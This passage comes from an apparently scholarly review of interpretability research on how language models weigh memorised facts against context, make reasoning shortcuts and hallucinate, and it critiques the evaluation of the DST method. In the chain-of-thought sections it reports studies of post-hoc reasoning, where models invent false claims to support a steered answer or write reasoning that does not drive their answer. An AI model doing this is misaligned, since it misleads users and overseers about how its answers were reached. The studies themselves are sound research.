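Prompts that contradict a well-known fact are a good test of the proposal, because memory and context support different answers. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) stated a false capital for a country and then asked for that country's capital. They made 62,992 prompts by combining 248 countries with other countries' capitals. When they gave London as the capital of Poland, they counted "Warsaw" as the memorised answer and "London" as the in-context answer.

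They first compared the answers with the models' training text of 210 million documents. Pythia models gave the memorised answer more often when the country was common in that text, and used the city in the prompt less often when that city was common. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, relied more on memory overall, starting with the most common countries. Training frequency influences which answer the model gives, as the associative account predicts. But this influence doesn't show that there is a separate process, just as the effect of belief on people's judgements doesn't.

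Yu, Merullo and Pavlick then looked for attention heads that favoured one of the answers. They applied the unembedding to each head's output and calculated

preference of a head = its contribution to the score for "Warsaw" − its contribution to the score for "London"

Pythia-1.4B has 384 attention heads. The candidates were heads whose preference was consistent across 200 prompts. Each candidate's value vectors, which determine the head's output, were multiplied by a factor α. Setting α to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the head's output, and a negative α reverses that output. The heads with the strongest effect in each direction were named the memory head and the in-context head.

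The most successful setting was α = −0.7 for the memory head. On the full set of prompts, in-context answers rose from 26% to 86%, and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. The influence of training frequency also disappeared. This is a large effect for one head out of 384, but a negative α reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it, so the result doesn't show what the model would do without the head.

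The opposite change was much harder to produce. Strengthening the memory head or weakening the in-context head raised the share of memorised answers by only about 6 percentage points. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick suggest that changing attention may not be enough because MLP blocks also store facts.

The memory head is also specialised. The directions it writes most strongly correspond largely to geographical words. Applying the same settings to a data set covering many kinds of facts, such as which company developed a product, made both memorised and in-context answers less common and invalid answers more common. The head seems to handle geography, so it can't be a general associative pathway.

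The positions of the heads don't support a fast memory and a slow context either:

| Model | Layers | Layer of the memory head | Layer of the in-context head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 15 | 19 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 35 | 25 |

The memory head comes earlier in one model, in the same layer in another and ten layers later in the third. All three memory heads are in the second half of their models. These are only the heads with the strongest effects, and components in earlier layers may also be important, but a general difference in depth should have produced a more consistent order.

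A head can also favour "Warsaw" without retrieving it, because its preference is the difference between two scores, and lowering the score for "London" is enough to make that difference positive. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found that the heads that favoured the factual answer mostly attended to the false word in the prompt and lowered its score. Such a head uses the context to support the memorised answer, so it doesn't belong clearly to either pathway. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), a reproduction study of such work, confirmed that changing the strength of individual heads changes the balance between factual and counterfactual answers.

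### Attention heads that retrieve facts

Other studies show that attention heads supply facts even when nothing in the prompt contradicts them. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examined how a model names the capital of a country. Two heads, in layers 9 and 10, attended mainly to the country's name and moved information about it to the final position. The head in layer 9 also did part of the conversion from country to capital. The head in layer 10 could not do this. It was active in many tasks and mostly amplified an answer that was already well supported.

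Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a similar mixture in prompts such as those asking which sport a person plays. Subject heads attend to the person's name and extract facts about that person. Relation heads attend to the words about playing a sport and extract many possible sports. Mixed heads do both, and MLP blocks add further support. The right answer scores highest because all these contributions add up on it.

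For example, suppose a subject head adds 2 points each to "basketball" and "Chicago", and a relation head adds 1 point each to "basketball", "football" and "tennis". "Basketball" has the highest total, 3 points, although neither head alone would have put it ahead of all the other words. Subject heads also extract facts that are irrelevant to the question, such as a sport when the question is about a country. If the other contributions are too weak to outweigh such a fact, the model makes an error, and explaining that error doesn't require a slow pathway that arrived too late.

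These results are evidence against the view that MLP blocks handle memory and attention handles context. The neurons that Gao and colleagues identified are further evidence against it, because they are in MLP blocks but can make models more likely to follow misleading text in the prompt.

Some evidence favours a division like the one Bhatia and colleagues proposed in 2025. *ReDeEP* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied models that answer from retrieved documents. It linked hallucinations to MLP blocks that add too much stored knowledge and to attention heads that fail to carry over the documents' content. This fits the proposed division quite well, at least for errors of that type. But an association between MLP activity and hallucination doesn't mean that MLP blocks are the only source of memorised answers.

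*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin et al., 2024) traced both sides of the conflict to attention heads in the later layers, which it called memory heads and context heads. Disabling one group or the other could shift a model towards the prompt or towards memory. This is better evidence for two separable sets of components than the single head in Pythia-1.4B. It also suggests that the two sets differ in what they read and write, not in which part of the layer they belong to or how early they act.

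*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder et al., 2024) found a single direction in one layer that controls how much a model relies on its context. Moving the hidden state one way along this direction made the model answer from the prompt, and moving it the other way made it answer from memory. This control could act on two separate pathways or on a single mechanism that weights each source. But the result makes a simple race between prompt and memory less likely in these tasks, because changing the control can decide the answer without making either source arrive sooner.

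### Two pathways for detecting errors

The pathways in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) concern how a probe can detect a wrong answer, not how the model produced it, so the paper is less direct evidence for separate fast and slow pathways than it appears. Luo, Peng and colleagues gave twelve models questions from four data sets and trained linear probes to separate hallucinated answers from correct ones. They then tested whether the information a probe used came from the question or from the answer itself.

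To test this, they blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", in every layer up to the one where the probe read the hidden state. The answer stayed the same throughout. They then sorted the cases by what happened to the probe's verdict:

- **Question-anchored:** the verdict changed between "correct" and "hallucinated".
- **Answer-anchored:** the verdict stayed the same.

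Luo and colleagues report that the probe's output shifted a lot in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones, and they take this as evidence for two distinct mechanisms. But some difference is guaranteed because they defined the groups by the same intervention. A continuous range of effects would also produce two groups if divided where the verdict changes. The grouping doesn't reliably track the size of the effect. If blocking the question lowers the probe's estimate from 0.95 to 0.55, the verdict stays the same and the case counts as answer-anchored. If it lowers the estimate from 0.55 to 0.45, the case counts as question-anchored, although the change is only a quarter as large.

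A preliminary analysis did not use these groups. For each attention weight A, Luo and colleagues calculated

saliency = |A × rate at which the probe's error changes with A|

The distribution of the question's saliency had two peaks, one near zero and one much higher, which suggests two kinds of case. But differences in the probe's confidence could produce the same pattern. For a linear probe trained in the usual way, saliency is proportional to the size of p − z, where p is the predicted probability of hallucination and z is 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a correct answer. For a real hallucination, the size of p − z is 0.01 if the probe predicts a probability of 0.99, and 0.4 if it predicts 0.6. Saliency can therefore be forty times lower just because the probe is confident and right, even if the probe depends on the question equally in both cases.

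Two further interventions give better evidence. When Luo and colleagues replaced the subject of the question with one from another question, the probe's output changed much more often in the question-anchored group. When they removed the question and gave the model only the answer, the output again changed substantially in that group and stayed nearly the same in the other. The classification therefore predicts the effects of interventions that weren't used to define it. Blocking random words of the question had little effect, which suggests that the key words matter. These results don't show that there are two mechanisms, since cases could differ gradually in how much the probe depends on the question.

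Question-anchored cases also had more accurate answers and involved better-known people and places. Luo and colleagues conclude that the question matters more when the model knows the fact. Another possible explanation is that blocking the question usually shifts the probe's output towards "hallucinated". That shift can change the label only for answers the probe had classified as correct, and those answers would be more accurate on average, whatever mechanism the model used. Comparing the two groups only among answers with the same original label would help distinguish these explanations.

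The distinction helps detect hallucinations. In Llama 3 8B, adjusting the answer's attention to the question according to the predicted group raised the detection AUROC on one data set, Natural Questions, from 0.702 to 0.791. This adjustment applied only when checking finished answers, so it did not change what the model wrote. Either group could include answers that came from a strong association and answers that the model worked out from its context.

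### How to separate two pathways

Evans and Stanovich's argument about time pressure suggests a test for language models, in which researchers disable each proposed pathway separately. Disabling the associative pathway should make the model follow the prompt more often, while disabling the contextual pathway should make it fall back on memory more often.

Opposite effects in a conflict are not enough by themselves, because the probabilities of the answers have to add up to one. Suppose "Warsaw" has a score of 3, "London" has a score of 2, and no other answer is plausible. The softmax function gives "Warsaw" 73% and "London" 27%. If an intervention lowers the score for "Warsaw" to 1, the percentages swap. "London" gains 46 percentage points although nothing has changed its own support. Any mechanism that ends in a choice between two answers will behave like this, so the test also has to include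 questions for which the model needs only one of the pathways:

| Question | Associative pathway disabled | Contextual pathway disabled |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Poland, with no capital in the prompt | Fails | Still answers "Warsaw" |
| The capital of an invented country, stated in the prompt | Still gives the stated city | Fails |
| The capital of Poland, with "London" in the prompt | "London" more often | "Warsaw" more often |

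The first two rows are the most important, because they show whether one ability can survive the loss of the other. If every intervention that removes the memorised capital also prevents the model from using the prompt, the two abilities probably share components. Researchers would have to choose the components using one set of questions, test them on another, and check for self-repair in later layers. They should also include facts from several subjects, since the memory head in Pythia-1.4B worked only for geography.

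Even a clear result in all six cells would not show that one pathway is faster. Testing speed would require something like the time pressure in the psychological experiments, such as removing late layers or reading out the answer early. If association is faster in the sense that it needs fewer layers, the model should lose its ability to use the prompt before it loses the memorised capital. The memorised and stated answers would have to be equally common words with the same number of tokens, because Gupta and colleagues found that these properties alone can change the layer at which an answer emerges.

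## Do competing associations explain reasoning shortcuts?

A model takes a reasoning shortcut when it answers a question but skips a step that the question requires. Bhatia and colleagues described two such errors in 2025 and attributed both to an association strong enough to outweigh the right answer. Larger experiments by other groups support part of that explanation. But some shortcuts seem to happen because the model begins the right calculation with too few layers left to finish it.

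### Musk and democracy

Bhatia and colleagues call the error about Elon Ganor a Reasoning Shortcut Hijack. Their diagram shows "Elon" and "tech" activating "Musk" so strongly that this link overpowers the path through the full name. They call the other error Analogical Collapse. The prompt was "A spark is to a wildfire as a single vote is to an...", and the answer should be "election", the larger event that a vote contributes to. The model answered "democracy", and the diagram shows a direct link from "vote" to "democracy".

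The evidence for each pattern comes from a single prompt. No experiment measured how often either pattern occurs or tested whether weakening the link to "Musk" or "democracy" restores the right answer.

The analogy is also a poor test of the idea. "Election" is one of the words most likely to appear near "vote", so a model could get this item right by association alone. The prompt also ends in "an", which can't come before "democracy", so a model that writes "democracy" has failed at grammar, which is simpler than analogy. In a better item, the right answer and a strongly associated wrong answer would both fit the grammar.

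### Finding the words that trigger an error

The 2025 version of DST borrowed its subsequence tracing from *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025), which tests the role of associations on a much larger scale. A subsequence is any selection of tokens from the prompt in their original order, whether or not they are next to each other. Its association with an output is

association = log [ P(output, given the subsequence in the prompt) / P(output) ]

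Suppose "Elton John" appears in 1% of a model's answers overall, but in 20% when the prompt contains "Lion King". The association between the two is then log 20, or about 3. In the paper's example, OLMo continues a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model names Elton John, who was not born there. Adding a sentence saying that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes this error more likely. That sentence is no evidence that the singer is Elton John, but it mentions a film he wrote songs for.

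Sun and colleagues propose that the associations of all the subsequences add up, and that the model hallucinates when the total for a wrong answer exceeds the total for the right one. If the wrong answer's total is much larger, the model is confidently wrong. If both totals are close to zero, as they may be for a very rare fact, the answer is partly due to chance.

The addition is only valid if the subsequences are independent, which strong triggers can't be. Two independent triggers that each make an output 20 times as likely would raise a probability of 1% to 400%. Subsequences also overlap, since every prompt that contains "Lion King" contains "King". The formula is therefore a rough guide to how evidence accumulates, and the tracing algorithm doesn't depend on it:

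1. Make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. For example, "born" might become "died".
2. Run the model on the variants and measure how strongly each token of the original prompt is associated with the error.
3. Keep the 20 best candidates, extend each by one more token, and measure again. Repeat until the subsequence reaches the desired length.

To check the result, the researchers kept the chosen tokens, usually half of the prompt, and filled the other positions in four ways, ranging from random tokens to sentences written by ChatGPT. They counted how often the same error came back. Averaged over seven kinds of task, it came back in 46.5% of outputs from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 19.8% when the tokens were chosen by the best competing method. For the seven-billion-parameter OLMo, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

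When asked to summarise a paper from its web address, GPT-4o instead described "Adam", a famous paper on training neural networks. Fragments of the address were enough to produce "Adam" again, even when the rest of the prompt was gibberish.

These percentages aren't adjusted for how common an output is in general. On one set of questions with numerical answers, every method that finished scored above 50%, so those errors probably come back easily whichever tokens remain. The difference between methods is therefore better evidence than the percentages.

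OLMo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could look there for the source of the associations. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contained the wrong answer. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. Outputs that are common everywhere would raise both numbers, so the correlation probably overstates the link somewhat. Still, together with the randomised prompts, it is good evidence that words occurring together in training text can trigger errors.

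To test the hijack directly with the same method, a researcher could keep "Elon" and "tech", randomise everything else, and count how often the model names Musk. This would show whether these two words cause the error, but not where in the network they do so.

### How shortcuts form during training

In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how such associations form. They trained small Transformers from scratch on routes through artificial graphs, where they knew every valid link, and found two kinds of error.

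**Path reuse** occurs when a model follows a memorised route that the prompt excludes. Each prompt listed some of the links in a ten-node graph and asked for a route that used only those links. Early in training, the models often used links from the full graph that were not in the prompt. Models trained on a fifth of the roughly four million examples eventually learned to follow the prompt, but those trained on a thousandth kept making these errors however long training continued. This resembles the context error of answering "Warsaw" when the prompt says that the capital of Poland is London.

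**Path compression** occurs when a model skips steps. These graphs had 1,000 nodes in clusters, and the prompt gave only the start and the destination, so the model had to recall the route. Accuracy was almost perfect at first but fell as training continued, from 97% to 85% in one graph with 50 clusters and only from 100% to 98% in one with ten. In the example analysed, the most common error was to jump to a node three steps away as if a direct link existed.

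Dai and colleagues suggest that the model confuses the next node with nodes that appear soon after it. Suppose ten nodes can follow node A, each equally often, and all ten lead to node H. Each of the ten is the next node 10% of the time, whereas H always appears two steps after A. If the model weights the next step at 80% and the one after at 20%, each valid node gets 8% and H gets 20%. The model then writes a link from A to H that doesn't exist.

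This is a precise version of the claim that co-occurrence can outweigh the right answer, and it needs only one mechanism. The experiments fit this account, but none tested it by changing anything inside the networks. The researchers' claim that the jumps favour well-connected nodes has little support. In their example, the average wrongly predicted node went from 0.06 standard deviations below the mean number of outgoing links to 0.025 above it, so it stayed close to average throughout.

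They also turned a graph of 500 people into short stories and trained new models on them. The models skipped the fewest people early in training and more later, although their error on the training objective stayed low. This test is closer to ordinary text, but the models saw the same small set of paths repeatedly, whereas a large language model sees most of its training text only a few times. It is therefore unclear how much path compression happens in the models people use.

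### When the model runs out of layers

A model can also fail at a multi-step question when no wrong answer is strongly associated with the question. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", it has to find John Lennon and then his wife, Yoko Ono. If it must answer immediately, it has to do both steps in one pass through its layers. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) found substantial evidence that models take the first step internally, but only moderate evidence for the second.

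Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, investigated why the second step fails. They wrote 82,020 such prompts. They then compared the prompts a model completed correctly with those it got wrong despite answering each step correctly when asked separately. They excluded prompts that the model could complete without the song's title or without the word "performer", since these might not need two steps.

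They then used Patchscopes to find the layer at which each name first became readable. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, "John Lennon" would typically appear at the end of "the performer of *Imagine*" around layer 8, and "Yoko Ono" at the end of the prompt around layer 17. The researchers propose that the second step fails when it starts after the only layers that store the necessary fact, which in this example is a fact about John Lennon.

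The timing supports this only partly. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right and at 11.9 when it was wrong. But in two of the six models, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures. Backpatching a later vector into an earlier layer corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, though luck may again account for some of these, because a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked.

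Associations can also make models look better at two-step questions than they are. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth may say "the United States" because the actress and the country often appear together, without retrieving 1984. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded answers that a model gave even when the question omitted the subject. Without these precautions, the models scored about three times as high on comparable questions.

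After the filtering, GPT-4o correctly answered only 7.6% of the two-step questions for which it knew both facts. When it could write out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% correctly. The 7.6% mostly reflects one kind of question, because 96% of the test set has a year as the intermediate answer. GPT-4o got 5.7% of those right, compared with 84.5% of the few questions whose intermediate answer is a country.

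A fixed number of layers can't by itself explain that difference, because both kinds of question have two steps. Using Patchscopes, Yang and colleagues found that another model, Mistral 7B, formed a readable intermediate answer more often for countries than for years. The strength of the first association may therefore determine whether the second step starts in time. If so, the two explanations are connected, and a strong association can help a model reason as well as mislead it.

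*Physics of Language Models* (2026) avoids the need for recall by putting all the facts in the prompt. The prompt gives three people's birth years, says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks when one of those other people was born. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, answered almost perfectly when the prompt stated the year directly, but most scored close to chance when they had to combine two statements. Only the Transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Famous names and missing knowledge can't explain these failures.

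The two causes call for different remedies, so trying each remedy can help tell them apart. If a trigger such as "Lion King" is responsible, removing it should help. If the model ran out of layers, removing incidental words should make little difference, but adding "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon" to the prompt should help a lot. Some errors may have both causes, because a model that hasn't finished the second step must still output something, and the strongest association is a likely output.

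### Is the answer fixed before the reasoning is written?

When a model reasons in writing, it can write down "John Lennon" and start the next step from the first layer. This might be the slow process that the two-pathway account requires, but only if the answer depends on what the model writes.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this with five small models on four two-choice tasks. Just before the reasoning began, a linear probe predicted the final answer with an AUROC between 0.81 and 1 on three of the tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. On logical deduction, where writing out the steps generally improved accuracy most, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.88.

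They then added the probe's direction to the hidden states, which often reversed the answer. The models sometimes generated false claims to support the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the researchers added the direction at every token during generation, which kept pushing the model towards the new answer until the end. The result therefore doesn't show that the state *before* the reasoning had fixed the answer. Changing only that state would be a fairer test.

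When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted misleading reasoning instead, every model changed more than half of its answers on a task about spotting anachronisms. The models usually didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers, but misleading reasoning could still change them.

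Larger models show a similar dependence on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two open models trained to reason in writing. On multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, a probe reading the model's hidden states could predict the final answer from near the start of the reasoning, well before another model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started much lower and improved gradually. Cutting the reasoning short and demanding an answer, a test that doesn't rely on the probe, gave the same pattern. Stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions, but only 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

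A probe for the final answer can also pick up the next name the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. A probe for the eventual answer was right 22% of the time, little better than the 19% expected by chance. With Qwen3-8B on recall questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next name. The experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, so the reason for the reversal is unknown. The Qwen3-8B result does agree with the early answers in DeepSeek-R1.

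### Does written reasoning reduce factual errors?

Reasoning can help a model recall even a single fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared three models with reasoning on and off. When they sampled up to 100 answers per question, the samples included the right answer more often with reasoning on. Questions that required several steps did not benefit noticeably more than simple ones, so the gain seems to come mainly from better recall.

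Part of the improvement from reasoning doesn't depend on what the model writes. When researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra tokens matter. They give the model more positions at which to calculate, but not more layers in sequence, because text fixed in advance can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. This improvement therefore doesn't show that the model had run out of layers.

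The content of the reasoning mattered more. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts the model had recalled, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain. Here associations help the model, since one true fact makes another easier to retrieve. But reasoning texts that contained a false fact were more likely to end in a false answer. Difficult questions might produce both kinds of error, but choosing texts without false facts also improved accuracy, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

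It is less clear whether reasoning makes models more reliable overall. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, found more hallucinations in reasoning models than in others. But these models also differ in their training, and giving a model more room to reason did not raise its rate. *HalluWorld* (2026) varied the amount of reasoning for two commercial models and measured the share of hallucinated answers:

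| Reasoning | GPT-5.5, all questions | GPT-5.5, causal questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, all questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, causal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 24.5% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| Low | 5.0% | 25.9% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| High | 4.8% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 25.9% |

Reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with reasoning, mainly on causal questions, and raising the reasoning effort from low to high changed little.

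Training may explain the higher hallucination rates in reasoning models if longer reasoning doesn't. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to decline a question, even an unanswerable one. However, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* and found no matched comparison establishing that any particular change improves reasoning while making a model less factual.

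Written reasoning can also create new triggers, because every sentence the model writes becomes part of its context. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes models that have learned a fact but state it wrongly partway through their reasoning because of the text that came before. In *PHRBench* (2026), adding hallucinated material to the context lowered accuracy by 7.7% on average and by 16.9% for GPT-5.2, the largest drop of any model tested. A model that uses its context well can answer questions that require more steps, but it may also be more easily misled by a false statement there, including one it wrote itself.

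## How strong is the evidence that these traces are true explanations?

An explanation of a hallucination is faithful if it describes what the model computed, and merely plausible if it only matches what a reader would expect the model to have computed. Bhatia and colleagues offer two results as evidence for DST. Language models acting as judges rated its explanations as more faithful than those of other methods, and its Contextual Alignment Score (CAS) had a correlation of −0.863 with error.

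### Judges without access to the network

Bhatia and colleagues compared DST with other methods on the *Racing Thoughts* prompts and on HALoGEN, a benchmark that covers false biographies, invented scientific references and imports of non-existent software packages. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Test | DST | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| *Racing Thoughts*, average over models | 0.71 | 0.59 (causal tracing) |
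| HALoGEN, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.56 (causal tracing) |
| HALoGEN, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.59 (sparse autoencoders) |

These differences are large, but their meaning depends on how the judges scored the explanations. In the 2026 protocol, a judge receives the prompt, the model's answer and the explanation, and scores the explanation out of ten. Up to four points are for identifying the relevant evidence in the prompt, four for "mechanistic plausibility", and two for being specific and free of contradictions. The instructions define a faithful explanation as one that identifies the evidence the model "likely used".

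The 2025 protocol also used a ten-point scale but had different criteria. Judges considered whether the explanation named the most influential words, whether its logic led to the answer, and whether it agreed with any reasoning the model had written.

Neither protocol gives the judge any hidden states or results of interventions. Suppose two models answer "Yes" to the bass prompt. One misreads "bass" as a fish, and the other answers "Yes" to every question. The explanation "the model ignored the concert and chose the more common meaning" is roughly right for the first model and wrong for the second. But the judge receives the same three texts in both cases, so it has no basis for scoring the explanation differently.

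The 2025 instructions include a worked example that makes this mistake. The prompt describes a trunk in a forest and asks whether it is an automobile part, and the model answers "Yes". The explanation given is that the model ignored the forest and defaulted to the automotive meaning, and the ideal response scores this explanation ten out of ten. Nothing in the prompt or the answer shows that the model ignored the forest.

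Another example suggests that judges may penalise a correct explanation. The prompt said that the capital of Chad had just been renamed Canberra and asked whether it was now called Canberra, and the model said "No". The explanation was based on real-world geography, and the judges gave it only 2.15 out of 10 because it disregarded the renaming. But the explanation may be correct, because a model that ignored the renaming and answered from memory would say "No". The judges seem to have marked the explanation down for describing bad reasoning, even though the model had reasoned badly.

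Bhatia and colleagues tried to validate the scores. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, rated 100 explanations and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the paper's own faithfulness metric, and a small informal study with people gave similar results. This shows that the scores are consistent, but judges who all lack the same information can agree and still be wrong, including people who read the same texts as the models.

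They also report a correlation of 0.89 between DST's explanations and the models' written reasoning. The 2025 judge prompt already included agreement with written reasoning among its criteria, so this correlation can't independently validate scores from that prompt. Written reasoning is also a poor standard. Cox and colleagues found that models sometimes invent false claims to support an answer. The 2026 appendix still lists agreement with written reasoning as part of the metric, although the new judge prompt has dropped it.

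In a final check, the researchers damaged good explanations on purpose, and the scores fell. The judges can therefore recognise an explanation that names an irrelevant word or contradicts itself, but they can't recognise a false one that reads well.

The comparison between methods may also favour DST because its output is easier to put into words, regardless of whether it is more faithful. DST produces words and links between them, which are easy to turn into a sentence about meaning for a judge to rate. Attention weights, which scored 0.19 and 0.30 on HALoGEN, are only numbers attached to the words of the prompt. On HALoGEN, a DST map also covers only one answer position, although a biography contains many claims. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not capture errors in long factual answers.

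A simple control would be to have a language model explain each error from the prompt and answer alone, then have the judges rate these explanations mixed in with DST's. If the model's explanations also scored around 0.7, the ratings would provide no evidence that DST had found anything inside the network.

### A score taken from the answer itself

The correlation of −0.863 is between the error and the CAS at the last layer. CAS measures the share of the hidden state's alignment that goes to concepts that fit the context. The model computes its answer from the last layer's hidden state, so some correlation is inevitable.

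If h is the final vector after rescaling and v is a token's row in the unembedding, then

score of the token = length of h × length of v × cos(h, v)

CAS is calculated from the same cosines. In the riverbank example, suppose the final cosines are 0.10 for "water", 0.12 for "mud" and 0.18 for "money". CAS is then 0.22 / 0.40 = 0.55, and if the rows have similar lengths, the model outputs "money". The low score and the wrong answer both come from the large cosine for "money", so we can't say the score caused the error. The concepts on DST's list at the last layer are also the most likely next words, so in a failed run the top concept is normally the start of the wrong answer.

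The correlation isn't guaranteed to be perfect, because several moderately supported concepts can together outweigh the winning one. But Bhatia and colleagues interpret it as evidence that loss of alignment is "a primary driver" of hallucination. To support that claim, they would need a score from an earlier layer, and that score should predict errors better than a baseline such as the probability of the model's top answer.

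It is also unclear what the correlation was calculated from. In the 2025 version, each point on the graph is one model's average. In the 2026 version, each point is one example, with its final score and whether the model hallucinated. A correlation across models would be a very different result from a correlation across examples.

Averaging leaves few data points. If the graph contained four models, as in the main comparison of explanation methods, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Better models might also have higher scores and fewer errors even if the score doesn't predict which answers are wrong.

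With single examples, the correlation is surprisingly high. An example is either right or wrong, so one of the two variables takes only the values 0 and 1. If the score follows a normal distribution, the correlation is greatest when one cut-off separates every error from every correct answer. With a share p of errors, that maximum is

φ(z) / √(p × (1 − p))

where z is the cut-off in standard deviations from the mean and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve there. When half the answers are wrong, the maximum is 0.399 / 0.5, or about 0.80. When a fifth are wrong, it is 0.70. A correlation of 0.863 in size is therefore impossible for a normally distributed score, however well it predicts errors.

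CAS need not be normally distributed. If it were close to 0.2 in nearly all failures and close to 0.9 in nearly all successes, the correlation could approach 1 in size. That pattern would fit a score that largely restates the answer. Plotting error rates for groups of examples could also produce a high correlation, because averaging removes much of the variation between individual examples.

### The same figures for two methods

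Bhatia and colleagues replaced both DST's mapping procedure and its score in the 2026 revision, but the two versions report the same correlation with error and the same tables of faithfulness scores. A different procedure would normally give at least slightly different numbers, so it is unclear which method these figures describe, and they can't count as separate support for both. New results for the 2026 procedure, with the scores for individual examples, would settle the question.

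The revision also warns that DST's maps can create an "interpretability illusion" and should be treated as evidence that needs corroboration.

### Many explanations for one network

Corroborating an explanation is hard because several different explanations can match a network's behaviour perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

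A network can compute XOR in different ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. It could also check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then combine the results. To understand how the network works, a researcher has to find out which method it uses and which neurons carry out each step.

Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit (a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output) with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that the neurons in each circuit could represent, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

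Interventions didn't narrow the possibilities to a single explanation. In a second search, the researchers started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. An assignment of neurons to steps passed only if changing those neurons had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. Even so, 159 assignments passed, including at least one for each algorithm.

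The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but no network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Selecting only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

The problem might not carry over from these networks to language models. An explanation of XOR has to be right for only four combinations of inputs, whereas a language model responds to an enormous range of prompts. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models might be different, but argue that anyone who believes this should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. If the rest of that network contains any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

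The small number of test cases is a concern for hallucinations. A DST map or an attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, so it has even less to match than an explanation of XOR, which must fit four cases. Many explanations could fit that one answer, and researchers need further interventions and related prompts to tell them apart.

Whether having several explanations is a problem also depends on their purpose. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to support prediction or control. Someone who wants the model to answer "No" to the bass prompt can use any map that leads to a reliable correction. But the claim that a fast pathway overrode a slow one is about which mechanism produced the error, so a reliable correction alone can't support it.

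### Patches that create the effect they measure

An intervention can also change an answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this happens when researchers replace only part of a hidden state, such as its position along one direction.

Suppose a hidden vector inside an MLP block has two numbers, and is (1, 0) for the concert prompt and (−1, 0) for the lake prompt. Later layers ignore the first number. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 in both runs. If a researcher copies the whole concert vector into the lake run, the second number stays at 0 and the answer doesn't change, so this block plays no part in distinguishing the prompts.

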